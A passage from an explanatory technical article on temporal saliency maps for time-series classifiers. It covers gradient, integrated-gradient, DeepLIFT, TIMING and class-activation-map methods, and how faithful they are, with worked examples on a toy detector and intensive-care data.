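# Temporal saliency methods for sequence classifiers: identifying which time steps a model relies on for its prediction

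## What a temporal saliency map is, and what it means for a model to rely on a time step

A temporal saliency map is a table of scores for a single prediction by a sequence classifier, a machine-learning model that reads a series of measurements in order and outputs a probability for each of several classes. Each score estimates how much the prediction depends on one moment in the series, or on one measured quantity at that moment. Such series come from hospital monitors, industrial sensors and wearable devices, and the people who act on the predictions often need to know more than the predicted class. The doctoral thesis *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025) gives the example of a physiotherapy patient whose exercise a model grades as incorrect. To improve, the patient has to know which part of the movement went wrong.

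Intensive care is a recurring example in this literature. In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) trained a model to estimate the risk that a patient will die within the next 48 hours. Its input covers 48 hours of 8 vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 20 laboratory measurements, along with fixed facts such as age. Every hour the model takes in new values and updates the risk. Suppose the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.6 at hour 30. A clinician will want to know which hours and measurements are behind the rise, and a saliency map is meant to identify them. But "behind the rise" can mean several things, and these meanings lead to different saliency scores for the same model and patient.

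### The models and the notation

A series has T time steps and D channels. A channel, which many papers call a feature, is one of the quantities that the instruments record in parallel. The value of one channel at one time step is an observation. The intensive-care model has T = 48 and D = 28, excluding the fixed facts, so a full map for its last prediction holds 1,344 scores, one for each observation. Some methods produce signed scores, which separate evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it, while others produce unsigned scores, which give only the size of the dependence.

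How an early observation reaches the output depends on the type of model. A recurrent network reads one time step at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, which it recomputes at each step from the new input and the previous hidden state. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a second vector called the cell state carries information over longer spans, and gates control its contents. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. As *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) explains, a gate value of 1 lets everything through. In the notation of Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, slightly simplified, the update is

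c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · z_t  and  h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t).

Here c_t is the cell state, z_t the candidate new content and h_t the hidden state. The forget gate f_t controls how much old content is kept, the input gate i_t how much new content is added, and the output gate o_t how much of the cell state is passed to the rest of the network. Content from hour 3 passes through 45 forget gates to reach hour 48. About 64 percent of it remains if every gate is 0.99, but less than 1 percent remains if every gate is 0.9. The intensive-care model uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is simpler than the LSTM and merges the input and forget gates into one.

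A one-dimensional convolutional network slides short filters along the series instead of keeping a running memory. Each filter multiplies a window of neighbouring values by a fixed set of weights and adds up the results. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used design with three such layers, whose filters span 8, 5 and 3 steps, so each position in the last layer depends on 14 consecutive steps of the input. The network then averages each filter's output over the whole series (global average pooling) and computes the class probabilities from the averages. Early steps therefore reach the output as directly as late ones do, but averaging discards the position of a pattern. *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* (2021) criticises this loss, arguing that the same local shape can mean different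 things at different times.

A temporal convolutional network (TCN) preserves order by using causal filters, which cover only the current step and earlier ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2018) extends the network's reach with dilation. A filter with dilation d combines values d steps apart, and d grows exponentially from layer to layer. Three layers with filters of length 3 and dilations of 1, 2 and 4 cover 15 steps. This window is called the receptive field, and it is a hard limit that recurrent networks don't have. An observation outside it cannot affect the output, so any nonzero score for that observation is a mistake.

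Models also differ in when they predict. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that give one label after the last time step, so each input needs only one map of D × T scores. The intensive-care model predicts every hour from the observations so far, and each prediction has its own map. One patient's maps contain 28 × (1 + 2 + … + 48) = 32,928 scores in total. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) uses one notation for both types, in which outputs start at step t_y, and t_y = T means one prediction at the end.

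When a model predicts risk every hour, a saliency map can explain either the level of risk at hour 30 or the change since hour 29, and the choice affects which observations count as important. Two groups ran tests on artificial data in which a hidden state selects the channel that determines the label. Tonekaboni and colleagues count that channel as important only when the state switches, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as important at every step.

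### Three meanings of "relies on"

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much the possible meanings of relying on a time step can differ. A detector with one channel stores the largest value so far, h_t = max(h_(t−1), x_t), starting from h_0 = 0. After the last step it outputs the probability p = sigmoid(4(h_T − 2)), where the sigmoid function maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The detector raises an alarm if any value goes well above 2. The example input x = (0, 5, 0, 0, 4, 0) has a spike at step 2 and a smaller one at step 5.

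| Input | Largest value | p |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 5 | 0.999994 |
| Step 2 set to zero | 4 | 0.999665 |
| Step 5 set to zero | 5 | 0.999994 |
| Steps 2 and 5 set to zero | 0 | 0.000335 |

Local sensitivity is the gradient of p with respect to one value, meaning the rate at which p changes when that value changes very slightly. At step 2 it equals 4p(1 − p), or about 0.000025, because p is already almost 1 and a slightly higher or lower spike makes almost no difference. At every other step it is exactly zero.

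The effect of removal is the change in p when an observation is taken out. Zeroing step 2 alone lowers p by about 0.0003 and zeroing step 5 alone does not change it, but zeroing both lowers p by about 0.9997, because either spike is enough to trigger an alarm. Anyone who tested the time steps one at a time would conclude that the detector relies on none of them, even though its alarm depends entirely on steps 2 and 5.

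Measuring reliance as a share of the joint effect means dividing that 0.9997 between the two spikes. If step 2 is removed first, the output falls by 0.0003, and removing step 5 then lowers it by another 0.9993. If step 5 is removed first, the output doesn't change, and removing step 2 then lowers it by 0.9997. Averaging over the two orders gives each step about 0.5, which is known in game theory as its Shapley value.

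All of these figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and the right one depends on what the user wants to do. An engineer worried about small measurement errors needs the sensitivity. A nurse who suspects that the reading at step 2 came from a loose sensor needs the effect of removing it, and the table shows that the alarm would have sounded anyway. Someone who wants a list of all the evidence for the alarm needs the shares. Even the shares can mislead about the mechanism. Step 5 gets a share of one half because its value of 4 would have set off the alarm without step 2, but that value never entered the detector's memory, which already held a 5.

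Removal and shares also depend on the replacement rule, which sets what replaces a removed observation. Filling both gaps with the series average, 1.5, instead of zero would leave p at about 0.12 and reduce the joint effect to 0.88.

### Why time series are harder than photographs

Time series normally contain duplicated evidence, like the detector's two interchangeable spikes. A patient's heart rate at two o'clock is usually close to what it was at one. In the intensive-care data, some of the repetition is exact, because Tonekaboni and colleagues fill the gaps between laboratory tests by carrying the last result forward. They therefore warn that deleting a single measurement does not eliminate its effect.

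The order of the observations also matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price has peaked. Recognising a peak takes three consecutive prices, and none of them is informative alone. A method that treats the T × D observations as unrelated inputs ignores this context. The number of observations is also a problem, because a map that marks 90 percent of them as important barely narrows down what the reader has to examine.

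Finally, people often cannot check the result by looking at it. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* that anyone can verify the explanation that a picture was classified as a rooster because of its comb, but a time series often means little to a viewer without specialist knowledge.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A specialist's approval of a saliency map does not establish that the model relies on the highlighted time steps. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. The paper is about language models, but its argument applies directly here. An explanation can have either quality without the other.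 Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations potentially the most dangerous, for instance when a judge relies on one to interpret a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The test also should not use human annotations of the correct evidence, because a good method must explain the model's wrong predictions too, and the model may have made those for bad reasons.

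Researchers working on time series do not always follow this advice. *TimeSAE* (2026) evaluates maps on electrocardiograms and treats the QRS interval, the sharp deflection that marks the contraction of the heart's main chambers, as the true explanation. A cardiologist might look there, but a classifier could have learned to use the spacing between beats or an artefact of the recording, and a map that faithfully showed this would score badly. The medical evidence and the evidence an accurate classifier uses probably overlap, so the comparison has some value, but it directly measures only plausibility.

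Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some input, so it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

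### How researchers score a map

Work on time series mostly uses two proxies. *CoLaX* (2026) uses both, as is usual, comparing the saliency map with the known answer where one exists and running a removal test where none does.

To check a saliency map against a known answer, researchers generate artificial series in which only certain observations carry information about the class, train a classifier on them, and see whether the map highlights those observations. In *AnchorMoE* (2026), for example, the series consist of 128 steps of random noise in four channels, and the class depends on one or two inserted shapes, such as a sine wave or a triangle, each 16 steps long. The test assumes that the classifier uses the informative observations, but Ismail and colleagues note that the classifier may not need all of them.

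The usual measures are precision, the fraction of highlighted observations that belong to the planted signal, and recall, the fraction of the planted signal that the map highlights. If 10 of 100 observations belong to the planted signal, a map that highlights only five of those 10 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Highlighting all 100 gives a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Both measures depend on the threshold score at which an observation counts as highlighted. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, move the threshold across that range, and report the area under the precision curve (AUP) and the area under the recall curve (AUR). AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It depends only on the ranking of the observations, whereas AUP and AUR also change with the spread of the scores.

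The measures can disagree. *ShapeX* (2025) reports an average gain of 58 percent in AUPRC over the next-best method but a slight loss in AUP. Figures from different papers also may not be comparable, since Ismail and colleagues plot precision and recall against the share of total saliency removed and weight observations by their scores.

A deletion test doesn't require knowing in advance which observations matter. The researcher ranks the observations by score, replaces the highest-ranked ones, and measures how much the prediction or the accuracy changes. A large change is evidence that the map is accurate. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) progressively replaces short stretches of each series and records how quickly accuracy falls, using a random ranking and a reversed one as controls. The replacement rule varies between papers.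 Tonekaboni and colleagues substitute the channel's previous value, which changes nothing where a laboratory result was already a copy of the one before. Crabbé and van der Schaar substitute the channel's average over time. Any rule can produce an off-distribution input, a series unlike those the model saw in training, and the model's prediction for such an input may mean little.

Many deletion tests use hospital records from the MIMIC-III database. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the de-identified records of 38,597 adults who received intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Vital signs appear about once an hour. The median intensive-care stay is 2.1 days, close to the 48 hours of data that the mortality model takes as input. Researchers gain access by completing a course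 on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement. A larger successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on software for querying it.

In these data, patients died in hospital in 11.5 percent of adult admissions, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 88.5 percent of the time, which makes accuracy a crude measure. Tonekaboni and colleagues instead report the drop in AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and their mortality model reaches about 0.79, so across all test patients a drop of 0.29 would reduce it to chance. Crabbé and van der Schaar, who trained their own model on the same task, report how many predictions stay the same after the replacement. This measure compares the model's predictions before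 and after the replacement, without using the patients' actual outcomes.

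## Gradient methods, from the plain gradient to integrated gradients and class activation maps

Gradients are the easiest source of saliency scores to compute, because training a network already requires them. During training, the software works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and computes how quickly the output changes with each weight. Continuing this backward pass to the input gives the rate at which the output changes with each of the T × D observations. The methods below differ in where they take these gradients and what they multiply them by. Some measure local sensitivity, while others divide the input's total effect among the observations. In the formulas, F(x) is the model's output for the class in question and x_(t,d) is the value of channel d at time step t.

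### The plain gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient method uses the rate of change itself as the score:

score(t,d) = ∂F(x) / ∂x_(t,d).

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the plain gradient to draw saliency maps for image classifiers, and the method works on time series without modification. A score of 0.02 for a heart rate means that the output rises at a rate of 0.02 per extra beat per minute. The sign shows whether the output would rise or fall if the input increased, not whether the input is evidence for or against the class, and many people plot only the absolute value. The scores also depend on the units. If an engineer converts a temperature channel from Celsius to Fahrenheit and adjusts the weights to match, every prediction stays the same, but the channel's scores shrink to five ninths of their size. Scores from different channels are therefore hard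 to compare unless the channels share a scale.

A bigger problem is saturation, in which the gradient is close to zero for an observation that decided the prediction. When the input to the largest-value detector from the previous section is (0, 5, 0, 0, 4, 0), step 2 scores only 0.000025, because p is already almost 1. Part of the problem can be avoided by taking the gradient of the quantity inside the sigmoid, 4(h_T − 2), which is 4 at step 2. But networks can also flatten out internally. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although raising x from 0 to 2 produced the entire output.

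Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the observed value, x_(t,d) · ∂F(x)/∂x_(t,d). In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, this product is exactly what each observation adds to the sum. The input's units cancel, but the scores now depend on where each channel's zero is set, and an observation of zero always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the map can never highlight the ball. Multiplying by the input doesn't fix saturation either, since step 2 of the detector still scores only 0.00012. Some relevance propagation rules reduce to this product.

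Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, compared these methods on a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, a convolutional network originally built for images. They started from an all-zero series, restored the true observations in order of their scores, and recorded the percentage needed for 90 percent of the predictions to match the originals. On a set of heartbeat recordings, the plain gradient needed 32 percent of the observations, gradient times input 18 percent, and integrated gradients, described below, 11 percent. On FaceDetection, which has 144 channels, the figures were 48, 26 and 63 percent. The ranking therefore differed between the two datasets, although the FaceDetection classifier was poor, with a weighted F1 score of 0.60 on a two-class task. The test may also favour integrated gradients, because that method measured contributions relative to the same all-zero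 series.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients:

score(t,d) = (1/n) · Σ_i ∂F(x + ε_i) / ∂x_(t,d),

where each ε_i is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The reasoning is that a gradient can fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount invisible to a person and found that the gradients for a single pixel changed substantially, so they argue that a local average is more meaningful than the value at one point. They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the input's range worked well, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye. Their experiments therefore show that the maps look cleaner, and leave open whether they are more faithful.

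For the detector, noise with σ = 0.5 is 10 percent of the range. In about 8 percent of the copies, the noise makes step 5 larger than step 2, so step 5 gets a score above zero, which it never gets from the plain gradient. But few copies come near the threshold of 2, so saturation remains and the average gradient stays below 0.0002 at every step.

The noise can also create new errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs, and estimates that noise from these copies makes up as much as 12.6 percent of a SmoothGrad map. In hospital data, for example, a noisy copy could have an oxygen saturation above 100 percent. Independent noise at each step also turns a smooth series into a jagged one, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

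### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) deals with saturation by following the output all the way from a baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues take a baseline x′, such as an all-zero series, and move in a straight line from x′ to x. They average the gradients along the way and multiply by the distance each observation has moved:

IG(t,d) = (x_(t,d) − x′_(t,d)) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_(t,d) dα.

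The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the detector with a zero baseline, the path consists of the series (0, 5α, 0, 0, 4α, 0).

| α | Largest value | p | Gradient at step 2 | Gradient at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.999994 | 0.000025 | 0 |

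The gradient at step 2 peaks where the alarm switches on, and the integral includes that peak. Step 2 scores 0.9997, about 40,000 times its plain gradient. Step 5 scores exactly zero because 4α is smaller than 5α at every point on the path.

The scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness:

Σ IG(t,d) = F(x) − F(x′).

Here both sides equal 0.9997. Completeness also lets us check the arithmetic, because a computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. The five points in the table give a total of 1.14, which is clearly too high, while ten evenly spaced points give 1.001. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5 percent, but used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

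Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the steps. The Shapley value gives steps 2 and 5 about half each, while IG gives everything to step 2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with the minimum of two inputs instead of the maximum, where one input rises from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. IG gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, while averaging over the orders of inclusion splits it equally, and they consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective. In the maximum example, step 5 gets nothing because of the path IG integrates along, not because of the sharp corner in the maximum function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that IG scores for networks with ReLU and maximum functions coincide with those for smooth approximations to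 the same networks.

The case for IG rests mainly on axioms, properties that its inventors think any attribution method should have. One is sensitivity, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single observation and the outputs differ too, that observation gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this in the example with x = 2. Another is implementation invariance, which requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims that IG was the only suitable method, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of axioms under which it is. Such proofs are only as persuasive as their axioms, and a nurse who wants a list of all the evidence for an alarm might well reject axioms that lead to a list without step 5.

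### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, first run the baseline through the network and record the value of every unit. They then run the actual input and note how far each unit has moved. Going backwards, they replace each gradient with a multiplier, the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input. Under their Rescale rule, which covers functions of one input such as the sigmoid, the multiplier is

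m = (y − y′) / (x − x′).

The input to the detector's sigmoid rises from −8 to 12 and its output rises by 0.9997, so the multiplier is 0.9997/20, or about 0.05. The gradient at the end point is much smaller, at 0.000006. Step 2's contribution is the multiplier times the factor of 4 inside the sigmoid times the 5 units that step 2 has moved, which equals 0.9997. The contributions again sum to the change in output.

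DeepLIFT with this rule also assigns no importance to step 5. Shrikumar and colleagues point out the problem for the minimum of two inputs, where the Rescale rule assigns all the importance to the smaller one. Their RevealCancel rule treats positive and negative contributions separately and is meant to come closer to the Shapley value.

DeepLIFT needs only a single pass, but it lacks implementation invariance, meaning that it can assign different contributions in two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two such networks. For the input (3, 1) and a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other, while IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. A DeepLIFT map therefore depends partly on how the network implements the function, which can vary with the programmer's choices or the training run.

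### Choosing a baseline when zero means something

IG and DeepLIFT both explain how the output differs from its value at a baseline, so their attributions depend on which baseline is chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. Time series often have no obvious equivalent. Suppose a model raises an alarm when a patient stops breathing, which a flow sensor records as a run of zeros. With a zero baseline, the factor x − x′ is zero at those steps, so they receive zero attribution. The baseline would also trigger the alarm itself, so its output would not be near zero.

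*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) applies IG to each combination of electrode lead and time, and describes the baseline as the absence of signal. But a flat line on an electrocardiogram can mean that the heart has stopped, so it is hardly a neutral baseline. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) makes a similar point about brain activity, which is rarely flat even at rest.

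What an all-zero baseline represents depends on how the data were preprocessed. Mercier and colleagues standardised their data to a mean of zero, so their all-zero baseline represents an average reading. This is often a sensible reference, but an average reading can matter too, for instance when a fever subsides and the temperature returns to normal. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) uses two baselines to check how stable its maps are. One is all zeros, and the other is random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which preserves the general level of activity but removes any pattern over time.

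A small change to the baseline can change which time step receives the most attribution. Suppose the detector's baseline is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) instead of all zeros. Step 5 now starts ahead, and step 2 overtakes it only halfway along the path, where both equal 2.5. By then p has risen from 0.018 to 0.88, so step 5 receives 0.86 and step 2 only 0.12. The model and the input are unchanged, and both baselines are well below the alarm threshold.

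GradientSHAP reduces the dependence on any one baseline by averaging over many. As Ismail and colleagues describe it, the method adds noise to the input, picks a point on the path between a baseline and the input, and computes the gradient there. It multiplies this gradient by the difference between input and baseline, then averages over many random draws. Apart from the added noise, this matches the expected gradients of *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which average IG over baselines drawn from the data. Expected gradients sum to the difference between the output for the input and the average output over the baselines. If the detector's two baselines are equally likely, the averaged IG scores are 0.56 for step 2 and 0.43 for step 5.

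GradientSHAP takes its name from the SHAP framework. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced that framework, which is based on Shapley values. The name can mislead because GradientSHAP still uses straight-line paths. With only the zero baseline and negligible noise, it gives step 5 a score of zero, whereas the Shapley value is about one half.

### TIMING: integrated gradients with intact segments

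In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object to using IG with a zero baseline on time series for two reasons. The first is that the path only rescales the series. At α = 0.4 every value is 40 percent of the original, so peaks and the order of rises and falls are preserved. IG therefore never measures how the output changes when a temporal pattern breaks up, for example when one value in a peak disappears and its neighbours remain. This objection is weaker for a baseline drawn from the data, because the path then blends two series and can change their shape.

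The other complaint is that the path passes through off-distribution inputs. In raw units, a patient at α = 0.4 might have a heart rate of 32 and a body temperature of 15 °C. The training data contained no such patients, and the model's gradients for them may mean little. Standardising the data reduces the problem, because shrinking every value towards zero then moves the patient closer to average. Even so, the gradients that determine a score can come from inputs quite unlike the one under study. In the detector, 96 percent of step 2's score comes from the part of the path where the spike's height is between 1 and 3, although its actual height is 5.

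Jang and colleagues respond by leaving parts of the series alone. They draw a mask M, a table of zeros and ones with one entry per observation. Where M is 0, the observation keeps its true value along the whole path. Where M is 1, it rises from zero as in ordinary IG. The score for one mask is

MaskingIG(t,d) = x_(t,d) · M_(t,d) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(α(M ⊙ x) + (1 − M) ⊙ x) / ∂x_(t,d) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The final score of an observation is its average over random masks in which that observation moves. Some of its neighbours then keep their true values while it changes, which breaks up temporal patterns, and every series on the path stays closer to the original.

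Jang and colleagues test a version called RandIG, whose masks preserve individual observations at random. TIMING instead preserves whole segments, because consecutive values often carry meaning together. By default, it draws 50 segments, each covering 10 to 48 consecutive steps of one randomly chosen channel. In the intensive-care data they use, with 48 time steps and 32 channels, this leaves more than half of the observations at their true values on average.

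Running a full integration for every mask would be slow. Jang and colleagues prove that averaging over masks and integrating along the path can be done in either order, so they draw one new mask at each point on the path. This takes the same number of gradient computations as ordinary IG, and a map takes about 0.04 seconds.

TIMING keeps sensitivity and implementation invariance but loses completeness. In the detector example, suppose each observation independently has an even chance of keeping its true value. If step 5 stays at 4 while step 2 rises, the alarm is already on and step 2 adds only 0.0003. If both rise together, step 2 adds 0.9997, so its average score is 0.5. Step 5 scores zero because step 2 is always either fixed at 5 or rising ahead of it. The scores therefore total only half of the change in output. Step 5 could receive a score only if it rose while step 2 stayed at zero.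 TIMING never includes this case, so the scores don't show that step 5 could trigger the alarm by itself.

Jang and colleagues compared the variants using cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which adds up the changes in output as the highest-scoring observations are removed one by one. A higher CPD is better. For a GRU that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III, with removed values replaced by zeros, IG scored 0.342, the best version with random points 0.354, and TIMING 0.366. TIMING's gain over IG is 0.024, or 7 percent, which is close to the standard error of 0.021. With averages as replacements, the three scores were 0.172, 0.175 and 0.177. Some choices of segments scored as low as 0.345, below the best version with random points.

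The gain was much larger on Boiler, a set of simulated sensor readings from hot-water boilers with faulty valves. When the test removed 10 percent of the observations, CPD rose from 0.752 for IG to 1.578 for TIMING. The same test gave increases of 35 percent on measurements from semiconductor manufacturing, 9 percent on MIMIC-III and 1 percent on the power use of two freezers. Gains also varied by model. On the mortality task, with 50 observations removed, CPD rose from 0.925 to 1.173 for a convolutional network but only from 0.103 to 0.109 for a transformer. The results therefore support keeping segments intact strongly for some combinations of data and model, but only weakly for the GRU on hospital records. They also don't show whether the gains come from addressing one of the two complaints or the other, since intact segments address both.

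DeepLIFT did much worse than IG on the mortality task, with a CPD of 0.142, although the two methods agree on the detector. This is possibly because a GRU multiplies gates by states, while DeepLIFT's basic rules cover only weighted sums and functions of a single input. A separate problem is that gradients in recurrent networks can shrink as they propagate back to early time steps, which none of these changes to the path is designed to solve.

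### Class activation maps

For convolutional networks, another approach computes saliency at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the input. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla et al., 2015) introduced the class activation map (CAM) for image classifiers that end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) adapted it to time series.

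Let A_k(t) be the output of filter k at position t in the last convolutional layer, which has L positions. Pooling averages each filter's output over time, and the linear layer multiplies the average by a weight w_k for the class. Leaving out the constant term, the class score before the final conversion to probabilities is

z = Σ_k w_k · (1/L) Σ_t A_k(t) = (1/L) Σ_t [ Σ_k w_k A_k(t) ].

Swapping the two sums turns the class score into an average over time, and the term in square brackets is the map:

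CAM(t) = Σ_k w_k A_k(t).

A class activation map requires no approximation and no baseline. A positive score at a position means that the filter outputs there raise the class score, and a negative score means that they lower it. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset of three shapes. The map highlights a sharp drop for one class, a sharp rise followed by a gradual fall for another, and a long plateau for the third.

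The derivation works only for networks that end this way, but for time series this restriction need not reduce accuracy. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared nine deep networks on 85 datasets, and the most accurate one ends in global average pooling. It is a residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weight w_k with the average gradient of the class score with respect to the filter's output, and then discard negative values:

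a_k = (1/L) Σ_t ∂z / ∂A_k(t),  Grad-CAM(t) = ReLU( Σ_k a_k A_k(t) ).

If the network ends in global average pooling, every gradient in the sum equals w_k / L. Grad-CAM is then the ordinary CAM divided by L, with negative values set to zero. This probably explains why CAM and Grad-CAM gave nearly identical maps in an experiment on skeleton data described in the review *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026).

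In other networks, averaging the gradients over time can lose information. Suppose a filter's output counts in favour of a class in the first half of a series and equally against it in the second half. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM ignores the filter. *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* avoids this in a network that gives different weights to different segments of the series. The method multiplies each filter output by the gradient at the same time step, Σ_k A_k(t) · ∂z/∂A_k(t), so the early and late weights stay separate.

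Both kinds of map usually lack a channel axis because the first convolutional layer typically combines all the channels, leaving a single score for each position in the last layer. *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024) applies CAM to recordings of rehabilitation exercises and interprets each score as the contribution of the whole body pose at that moment. A patient would learn when the movement went wrong but not which joint was responsible. Processing groups of channels in separate branches can partly restore this information. *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Classification of Circulating Tumor Cell Phenotypes in Microfluidic Devices* (2026) uses one branch for cell position and another for velocity, and applies Grad-CAM to each to produce two maps.

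### How the time axis becomes blurred

Each score in a class activation map belongs to a position in the last layer, and that position depends on a whole window of the input. The window covers 14 time steps in Wang and colleagues' three-layer network, described in the previous section, and 40 in their residual network, which stacks three blocks of this kind. The window's width matters more for short series. The series in the datasets that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used range from 24 to 2,709 steps, so a 14-step window spans more than half of the shortest and about 0.5 percent of the longest. A 40-step window is longer than the entire 24-step series, so a map with 24 separate scores would look more precise than the network allows.

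Causal filters also shift the map later in time. In a temporal convolutional network with a receptive field of 15 steps, the score at step 30 depends on inputs from steps 16 to 30. The map plots that score at the end of the window, so a high score may appear well after the event that mattered.

Many networks also shorten the series with strides, which move a filter several steps at a time, or pooling layers, which merge neighbouring positions. The last convolutional layer then has fewer positions than the input has time steps, so the map has to be stretched to the original length. In the AlexNet that Mercier and colleagues trained, for example, the last convolutional layer has one position for every 16 input steps, and each position depends on a window of up to 99 steps. They did not apply Grad-CAM to this network, but for a heartbeat recording of 140 steps, the method would produce nine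 scores. Interpolating these scores into a smooth curve of 140 values would add no information.

Current applications use Grad-CAM despite this loss. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) interpolates a coarse Grad-CAM map to the length of a seismic recording and describes the result as adequate for finding the main bursts of energy from two types of seismic wave. *Exploring how deep learning decodes anomalous diffusion via Grad-CAM* (2024) instead assigns each score to a stretch of a particle's trajectory. It reports that erasing high-scoring stretches reduces accuracy more than erasing others, which is evidence that the map identifies important stretches, but not that it identifies important single time steps.

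Measurements of this blur are easier to find for images than for time series. Zhou and colleagues compared a network whose last layer had a 7 × 7 grid of positions with a modified version that had a 14 × 14 grid. The error in locating objects fell from 49.3 to 43.0 percent, even though the modified network was worse at classifying the images. They attribute the difference to the finer grid, but they had also changed and retrained the final layers. For time series, *MSTAR* (2024) visually compares filter outputs in a network for electrocardiograms. Filters with a receptive field of one step preserve the timing of the signal, while wider filters and deeper layers blur it.

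Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer would give finer time resolution, because each position covers a shorter window and there are usually more positions. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found on images that the maps became much worse at distinguishing between classes as they moved to earlier layers.

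## Why recurrent networks' maps favour the last time steps, and models built to avoid it

In a recurrent network that predicts from its final hidden state, the last time step is one update away from the output, and the first of T time steps is T updates away. The gradient for an early observation passes back through all of those updates and often shrinks at each one, so early time steps get saliency scores near zero even when the prediction depends on them. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) called this problem vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

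### How the gradient fades

By the chain rule, the gradient of a class score S with respect to the input at step t is

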